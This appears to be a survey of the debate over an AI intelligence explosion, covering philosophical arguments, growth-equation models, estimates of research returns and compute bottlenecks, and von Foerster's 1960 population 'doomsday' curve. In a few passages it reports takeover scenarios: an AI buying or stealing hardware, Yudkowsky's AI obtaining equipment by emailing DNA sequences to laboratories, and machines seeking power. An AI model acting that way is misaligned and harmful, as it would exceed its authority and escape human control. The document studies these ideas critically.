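Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration and says it proves nothing about AI, but it shows the difference between the size of a return and the time it takes to arrive. An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory after every improvement could get large returns and still improve slowly.

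He describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce 6.908 units of improvement, and putting those back in raises the total to 6.915. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would then achieve little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", AI systems gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up without any one system getting far ahead of the others. In an intelligence explosion, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more hardware, without having to wait for factories to build it.

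Yudkowsky's case for high returns relies partly on evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so better brains apparently did not get exponentially harder to produce. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence because elapsed time is a poor measure of how much selection occurred, and what was hard for natural selection may be easy for programmers, or the reverse. His better argument is that humans have invented agriculture, science and computers without ever being able to use the gains to make their brains larger or faster, while an AI could.

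The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the issue as a fraction, which Thorstad reproduces:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The formula divides the first by the second to give the rate at which intelligence grows. This is true by definition, so the argument depends on what Bostrom assumes about the two quantities. If optimisation power rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In that model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

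To argue that improvement would get easier, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, citing Moore's law combined with better software as a rough precedent. Thorstad answers that the effort was nowhere near constant. By 2014, doubling chip capacity took about 18 times as much research as it had in 1971. Recalcitrance therefore rose in the only historical example Bostrom cites here.

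### Harder ideas, more researchers

Thorstad thinks almost all research gets harder as it progresses. He compares it to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so giving them to AI systems would not remove it. He adds that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence.

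But progress can still speed up as ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. In Good's loop, each improvement adds to the research workforce, which a new drug does not. Ord shows that a standard economic model in which ideas keep getting harder to find can still produce runaway growth once AI supplies the research labour, depending on the numbers used.

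Moore's law is a useful test. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while the effort needed for each doubling rose only about eighteenfold. If the chip researchers had been programs whose output rose in line with the number of transistors, their output would have grown over 100,000 times as much as the difficulty did.

That assumption is very uncertain. Thorstad cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He also points out that if intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and he asks what that could mean.

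Some of this depends on the choice of scale. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if you measure intelligence logarithmically, and chess and Go ratings already work roughly this way. Every 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The choice of scale does not explain the results for weather forecasts. Overall, Thorstad has a good case against the view that the explosion is certain or the default, but a weaker one against the view that it has a fair chance of happening, because in most of his examples the results of research were not used to do more research.

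### Environments and bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, thinks intelligence emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment rather than from the brain alone, so improving only the brain will achieve only so much. In *François Chollet*, an interview clip from AI Podcast, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically does not explode because, when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

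In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's reasoning would not also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, which also have bodies and environments. He notes that human brains evolved on Earth but still worked on the Moon. He grants that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but asks why it should need a lot. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and took three days to surpass everything human players had worked out.

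Go makes this look easier than it is. The rules are complete, a practice game takes almost no resources, and the program always receives the result. A chemist has none of these advantages. AI research falls somewhere in between, since most of its experiments run on computers. A self-improving AI's most important environment is probably a data centre. If so, Chollet's objection becomes a more tractable question about whether there is enough computing power to test all the new ideas.

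Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) investigates whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whether AI research faces a limit like Thorstad's depends on the answer. If they can, an enormous supply of AI researchers could get by with the chips it had. If every advance needs its own large experiment, the extra researchers will mostly be waiting for computing power.

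Yudkowsky expects clever agents to find ways around most obstacles. In MIRI's reply, he guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster, with no comparable increase in computing power, might still make progress 50 times faster. He may be right, but the figure is a guess, and Chollet's side offers only a different guess.

### Faster dogs

Vinge doubted that a dog would gain any human insight by thinking faster, and Walsh turned this doubt into an objection to the intelligence-explosion argument. Proponents of the Singularity point out that chips are much faster than brain cells. Walsh objects that speed alone doesn't produce greater intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

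Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried. He thinks a dog might well learn to play a decent game with thousands of years of training, and he calls Walsh's argument speculation until someone can test it on an accurately simulated dog. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues more convincingly that an AGI could also have more powerful ways of representing a problem, which would change the quality of its thinking as well as its speed. The dog is also a misleading starting point, because it can't do any AI research at normal speed and speeding it up wouldn't change that, whereas speeding up a competent researcher would produce research sooner. Walsh's objection does succeed against people who predict when superintelligence will arrive from computing power alone.

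He also asked why human intelligence should be the tipping point, since Copernicus and Darwin had taught us that we are less special than we like to think. Yampolskiy answers that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that a universal computer can. But this can't be the reason, because a laptop with unlimited memory could do so too. A simpler explanation is that humans have been designing AI, so a machine that matches them at this can take over the work. Chalmers allows that the loop could in principle start with a system that is far less intelligent than us in general but good at improving itself.

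Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence. Walsh agrees that we are probably not at the limit, but sees little reason to assume that it is far above us. In 2016 he still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, and thought people might "have to program much of this painfully ourselves".

### One quantity or many, one mind or many

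All these arguments treat intelligence as something a machine has more or less of. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against this view, which it calls the linear model. If AI is "strange", even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at obvious tasks, and a brilliant result on one kind of test does not justify conclusions about performance on other kinds.

*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that intelligence only has to exist in the fuzzy way all concepts do. That is probably enough to make the argument meaningful, but it doesn't give a figure like "10% more intelligent" a definite sense.

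Chalmers improves the argument by removing the word "intelligence". His version applies to any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since a good enough programmer can write a program that programs even better. If gains in that capacity hold up, it will explode, and so will any other ability that keeps rising with it, even more slowly. This version supports a narrower conclusion, because not every ability may rise in this way. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is a plausible candidate for rising with design ability, and the capacity to be happy a less plausible one. If AI is strange in the way the critics describe, a machine might become extremely good at improving code and remain mediocre at diplomacy. Ord makes a related criticism of recent economic models, which mostly measure how efficiently AI runs. He says they describe an "efficiency explosion", and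 that the intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled.

In the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the usual image of a single titanic mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and language let people build on what others had learned. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, but the system he worked in was, for practical purposes, more intelligent than he was. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" in the next leap, as billions of people work with even more AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results.

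Their main experimental evidence comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like an argument among several points of view, and the team found that this accounted for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. This is good evidence that debate improves reasoning, even inside one model, but weaker evidence about what happens when AI designs AI.

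Good's inference also doesn't require a single mind. Its seven lines read much the same if "a population of AI agents" replaces "machine". Yudkowsky wrote "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. He was more skeptical of crowds, however, and in MIRI's reply he cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. He attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech, a limit that AI agents might not share.

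Evans and colleagues do change the likely source of delay. If progress depends on institutions and on people learning to work with agents, it may go no faster than institutions can adapt. They also use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Good did, counting the rise of language as an earlier one and saying that the present one "is already here".

### What reasoning can and cannot settle

| Step | Does reasoning settle it? | What it depends on |
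|---|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can | Yes | The definition of "ultraintelligent" |
| Steady 10% gains reach 100 times human ability in 49 generations | Yes | Arithmetic |
| People can build a machine that matches them at AI research | No | Engineering |
| Gains do not shrink too quickly | No | Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them |
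| Each generation arrives soon after the last | No | Chips, experiments and factories |
| Other abilities rise along with skill at AI research | No | How abilities go together in machines |
| Nobody prevents it | No | What people, governments and the machines themselves want |

Gains over a limited number of generations of self-improvement do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration either, according to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the research. The survey recommends studying the gains together with the time and resources each generation takes. The three sequences in the table above are identical after one generation, and a noisy test could easily fail to tell them apart after two or three.

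No step in Good's argument or Chalmers's mentions robots or virtual reality. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets its first physical equipment by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Chalmers discusses brain simulation as one of several possible routes to AI. He takes up mind uploading separately, when he asks what place humans would have in a world with superintelligence. The conclusion that people will live in simulated worlds requires a further premise, either that they would choose to live there or that something would put them there.

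A machine revolt also needs premises about motives. Thorstad identifies the two that Bostrom and Yudkowsky use: that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that most goals would give a machine reason to acquire power and resources. Neither follows from Good's argument, and people can accept an intelligence explosion while rejecting both. The popular image makes this easy to forget. Yudkowsky complained in MIRI's reply that when he mentioned his AI work in a ride-share, the driver said "Oh, like Skynet!" about half the time, meaning the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

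## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

Whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion or slow to a halt depends on quantities that researchers have been modeling since at least 1985. That year the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a toy model of the speed explosion, which Ord has brought back into the discussion. In the model, AI does the work that keeps Moore's law going, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 2 years, infinitely many doublings are complete by the end of year 4.

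Moravec later noticed that the machines need not get exponentially faster. Suppose the first generation takes 2 years to design its successor. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times in years are 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the design times shrink too slowly and their total grows without limit.

Solomonoff's model has obvious faults as a forecast. Each doubling of chip capacity has needed more research than the last, and new chips need new factories. Current models therefore allow for ideas becoming harder to find, and most hold the supply of chips fixed, so all progress must come from better software. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this route could be especially fast because it does not have to wait for new chips to be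 made.

### The growth equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is usually software efficiency, or how much work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The argument is about the other two letters.

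- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers get about 1.6 times as much done, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage improvement that the same researchers can make in a month falls by a factor of 2^β.

Once AI can do all the research, L no longer depends on hiring. It depends on how many AI researchers the computers can run, which is the amount of computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

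dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, k. With p standing for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = kA^p

The table shows what happens when k is 1 and A starts at 1. The last column is for a version of the model in which improvements feed back into research only every six months.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 1.5, half-year steps |
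|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite | 8.8 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20 | – | 72 |
| 5 | 12 | 148 | – | about 25 million |

If p = 0.5, A keeps rising but its percentage growth falls, because ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. If p = 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If p = 1.5, A becomes infinite at year 2, which is a mathematical singularity. Solomonoff's model corresponds to p = 2, which holds, for example, if doubling the number of researchers doubles their output (λ = 1) and ideas never get harder to find (β = 0).

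If p is above 1, A goes to infinity in this example after 1/(p − 1) years, which is 10 years for p = 1.1 and 100 years for p = 1.01. A value of p above 1 is therefore not enough by itself to make this happen soon.

Most papers report a different number, λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Under full automation, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, because this adds more labour than steady growth requires, and slows down if r is below 1, because it adds too little. The conditions r > 1 and p > 1 are equivalent when β is positive, but r and p are different numbers, and Ord uses the letter r for the exponent.

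Automation would also cause a one-off jump in L, whatever r is. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large it might be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Leading AI companies employ thousands, so progress could speed up sharply on the day of full automation even with r below 1, and then gradually slow down.

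### When feedback takes time

The growth equation assumes that every improvement, however small, immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, someone has to train, test and deploy a new AI system before it can do any research. The last column of the table allows for this crudely by raising A only once every six months, by half of A^1.5. After two years, when A in the growth equation has reached infinity, A in this column is only about 8.8.

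A still grows very quickly, rising by 50% in the first half-year, doubling in the fourth and growing 184-fold in the tenth. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it is finite on every date, because only a finite number of half-years come before any date and each adds a finite amount.

Ord generalized this in August 2026. He calls the time taken by each trip round the loop the generation time. If feedback comes in separate rounds, there is a mathematical singularity only if both A grows without bound and the generation times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

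In one of his two extreme examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, so A goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, there is no singularity, because those times have no finite total. In the other example, round n adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 years, which produces a singularity after about a century. Anyone living through these two histories would call the first one the explosion, so the presence of a mathematical singularity in a model is a poor guide to how dramatic the change would be.

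Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly reach a minimum. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while developing a better way of training models takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes AI good at research, so those gains would soon run out. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while generation times fell, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. In a hypothetical case where each round brings a 10% gain, shortening rounds from a year to a week would raise growth from 10% a year to about 140-fold a year.

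His result therefore removes the infinity but leaves most of the danger. Even a steady tenfold speed-up that didn't change the shape of the curve would fit a decade of AI progress into each year. Kurzweil's argument didn't need the infinity either. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord cites, he preferred an equation for growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, since it was hard to explain how "infinite knowledge" could come out of "a finite world".

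### How much warning there would be

The growth equation gives a single date for its singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) opens with the curve that Heinz von Foerster fitted to world population in 1960, and replaces the equation's single date with a range. In its model, improvements arrive at random moments, more often as A rises, and each multiplies A by the same factor. With λ − β set at 0.39 and software efficiency initially doubling about every 4.5 months, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months.

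They also calculated how soon an observer could distinguish this process from steady exponential growth, allowing a 5% chance of error. That time depends mainly on the size of the improvements.

| Each improvement raises A by | Average date of the singularity (months) | 5–95% range (months) | Improvements the observer has to see | Average date of the verdict (months) | Average time left (months) |
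|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small gains, the observer reaches a conclusion with most of the time remaining. The observer needs about 17 months if progress consists of doublings, and by then it is already more than ten times as fast as at the start.

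This observer has unrealistic advantages. She sees every improvement the moment it arrives, and she knows both the original rate and how much each improvement would speed up the process if it were accelerating. If she did not know the original rate, she would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though the team has not proved this. Someone with access to a company's internal records, however, might have evidence that the model leaves out. Li and colleagues offer the dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

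They also worked out what would happen if a developer moved part of the AI workforce to other work, such as safety research. Moving a fixed share only postpones the singularity. Growth slows to an exponential only if the share keeps rising, reaching 47% by the time A is ten times today's level and 85% by the time it is a thousand times today's level.

Their results agree with Ord's on the effect of delay. In a version where each improvement can help with research only after a fixed delay, there is no singularity, however short the delay. With a three-month delay, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

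### Estimating r

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They took the rates of improvement from earlier studies and measured effort by counting published papers.

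The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The range with a 90% probability of containing the true value is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold a year, while the efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1, unlike the estimate based on papers.

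Several of the errors have a known direction, but their combined effect is unknown. Language models use a key technique from computer vision, and OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities, so both methods miss some of the relevant effort. University research probably grew more slowly than the companies did, so including it would raise r. Most estimates also omit the gains developers make after the main training run, and including those would raise r too. But Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, give large gains only at large scale, so r would probably be lower if the supply of chips were fixed.

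Chan and colleagues used the estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. The averages across the three fields were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which imply that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace would reach ten times the original after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

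A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio r = λ/β is sound even if the individual values are not. But the 17-month estimate also depends on the difference between λ and β, so halving both lengthens it to about 32 months while leaving r unchanged.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers software improvements alone. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If that is right and the supply of chips stops growing, a tenfold increase in the pace of software progress would make overall AI progress about five times as fast.

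The value of r is also uncertain. Li and colleagues fitted a probability curve to the range from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the singularity is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. If r is barely above 1, growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, but almost nobody would notice it for years.

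### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow or stop the loop: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time no matter who does them.

The growth equation includes diminishing returns through λ and β, but it treats both as constants. They can't stay constant forever, since r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Economists have tested the equation on research that grows by a few per cent a year, but these models apply it to a workforce that could grow a hundredfold in months. With infinitely many researchers, the equation gives infinite progress at once, although, as Ho and Whitfill say, real researchers still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

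Computing power may be the most important of the four. AI researchers need it for experiments, and if the supply is fixed, extra researchers have to share it. Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter using a standard formula in which labour and computing power can only partly replace each other. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, the number that has to exceed 1 is a third of r. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, so the same data suggest a fizzle rather than an explosion.

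Ho and Whitfill's formula applies when the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, σ (sigma), is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for the usual condition, r > 1, to apply. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power limits what any number of researchers can do. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI.

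Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The price of computing power fell steeply compared with researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If they did so because computing power was getting relatively cheaper, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

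They then assumed that the experiments that matter are those close to full size. Because the largest models have grown enormously, such an experiment uses far more computing power than it once did, and its price has risen faster than researchers' pay. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ becomes −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

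The available data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at each company, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, every company had enough computing power for the same number of full-size experiments every year, so they admit that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is based on better data, but it depends on the assumption that experiments don't need to grow with the models, which is the point in dispute.

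More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full-size training runs in the same proportion. Small experiments help if researchers can use them to predict full-scale results. But a fixed ability to do this, such as learning from tests at a thousandth of full size, only raises the limit on progress. To avoid a limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from ever smaller tests.

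The ceiling on the speed of progress can also be very high. In the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that if σ is about 0.83, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about thirty times. That assumption rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but a year's progress at the present pace would then take 12 days.

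Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now generate their own attempts at problems and learn from the ones that work. This approach should suit AI research fairly well because an AI agent can change some code, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less well because laboratory results come slowly. A feedback loop that works in AI research could therefore improve AI's abilities there faster than in other fields.

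Tasks that resist automation limit how much AI can speed up research. In the simplest version of this limit, from Thorstad, research can speed up at most tenfold if a tenth of the work stays at its old speed. But that tenth may shrink as technology improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect separately from AI's ability to do more research with the same computing power. If each doubling of the technology halved the share of tasks that only people can do, Thorstad's limit would rise from tenfold to twentyfold and then fortyfold. The outcome therefore depends on how fast that share shrinks, and nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

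Training a new model is the clearest example of a slow process, and it can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model after its main training. Eth and Davidson also expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs, which would let progress keep accelerating. But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't use the same gain to train a more capable model. By Ord's result, if every round of improvement requires a training run, any minimum training time rules out a mathematical singularity. How fast progress could become before reaching that limit is an open question.

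### What the models measure

Most of these models describe AI researchers becoming more numerous rather than more intelligent, as Ord's phrase "efficiency explosion" implies. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would probably have little effect on the world. The models could underestimate how fast research would accelerate if greater intelligence is worth far more to research than greater numbers, or overestimate it if intelligence grows much more slowly than efficiency.

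The choice of measure can create a singularity. Suppose A is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, A goes to infinity, although its score has only reached 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long a task takes a skilled person, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI could do every task of the kinds tested, but there might still be important things it could not do.

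Models can show which measurements would matter. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break the loop into links and ask how much each link affects the next. For example, p in the growth equation combines two effects of better software, which enlarges the AI workforce but also makes further ideas harder to find. They then roughly estimate the strength of the whole loop, using an index that combines scores on many AI tests. By their calculation, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggested that the actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared. So in September 2026 the loop did not seem self-sustaining, but the figure had been rising.

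Crossing the 15% line would be evidence of acceleration at that moment, but it would not show how far the acceleration would go, because returns can rise for a while and then fall. Ord makes the same point about mathematical singularities. They depend on the whole curve, so no measurement over a limited stretch can confirm one or rule it out. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the beginning of a singularity, but there would never be one if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month.

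Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments instead. An AI company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how many improvements they find. It could also test whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones, which bears directly on the gap between the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10. But a test at the largest scale needs as much computing power as training one of the most advanced models, and only a handful of companies have that much.

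## Historical growth curves and the dates predicted from them

On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula by which the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That Friday has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted them best:

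N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The bracket is the time left until the singularity. The growth is hyperbolic because the exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves.

| Middle of | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
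| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2005 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 4.6% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 29% |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. But the good match in the early 1990s was partly luck. Population growth had peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had been slowing ever since, whereas in the formula it keeps speeding up. In 1990, more than twenty years after the acceleration had stopped, the formula was still only 4% out. The actual population fell below the prediction in about 1993, and the gap then widened quickly.

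Population growth fell below the curve because people had fewer children. The birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing smaller families. This is a little unfair, because the 1960 paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. The three engineers thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families. They were right that smaller families were the remedy, but they didn't expect most of the world to choose them without such a mechanism.

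They were also partly joking. Von Foerster picked the day because it was his birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the predicted range extends to 2032. *Time* reported in 1960 that he did not believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says von Foerster meant to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate from the past when people can adapt. The original paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years.

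Demographers were still annoyed. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reposts *Science*'s account of the dispute, including the objection that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. This is true, but the formula doesn't give a doubling that fast until the spring of 2025, when it already puts the population above 100 billion. A better objection is that the formula has the entire world growing at 4% a year by 2002, and no large population grows much faster than that. Kenya, one of the fastest-growing countries on record, grew at just under 4% around 1980.

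Von Foerster and colleagues defended the extrapolation by pointing out that, in years, it went only 4% beyond their last observation. But their curve doubles only about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many times between 1958 and the singularity. Hyperbolic curves always have this problem, because there is no data for the part that makes them alarming.

### One curve or several

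The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using population estimates from 10,000 BC, when there were perhaps 4.5 million people, to 2023. He plots 1 divided by the population against time. If growth is hyperbolic, the points fall on a straight line that slopes down towards zero, and the singularity is the date when the line would reach zero. Exponential growth gives a curve that approaches zero but never reaches it.

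He finds that a single hyperbola does not fit the last two thousand years. Until about 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took nearly three thousand years to triple. It then grew a little faster than exponentially until about 1700. The points lie on the straight line, which would reach zero in 2030, only from 1700 to 2000. After that they bend away from it. For the year 1, von Foerster's hyperbolic formula gives a population of about 95 million, while most modern estimates are between 170 and 300 million.

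The two papers disagree most about how early the date could have been predicted. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, given their equation and the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This calculation assumes that the equation is right and estimates only how tightly the data would fix its constants. Yakovenko fitted the period before 1700 separately and got a singularity in the year 3130, so a forecast made in Elizabeth's time would have been off by about 1,100 years. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels, which could not have been predicted from the earlier data.

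Even where the growth curve fits well, the data don't determine the date very precisely. Johansen and Sornette, whose work Yakovenko discusses, tried fitting data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three dates fitted reasonably well, with slightly different exponents.

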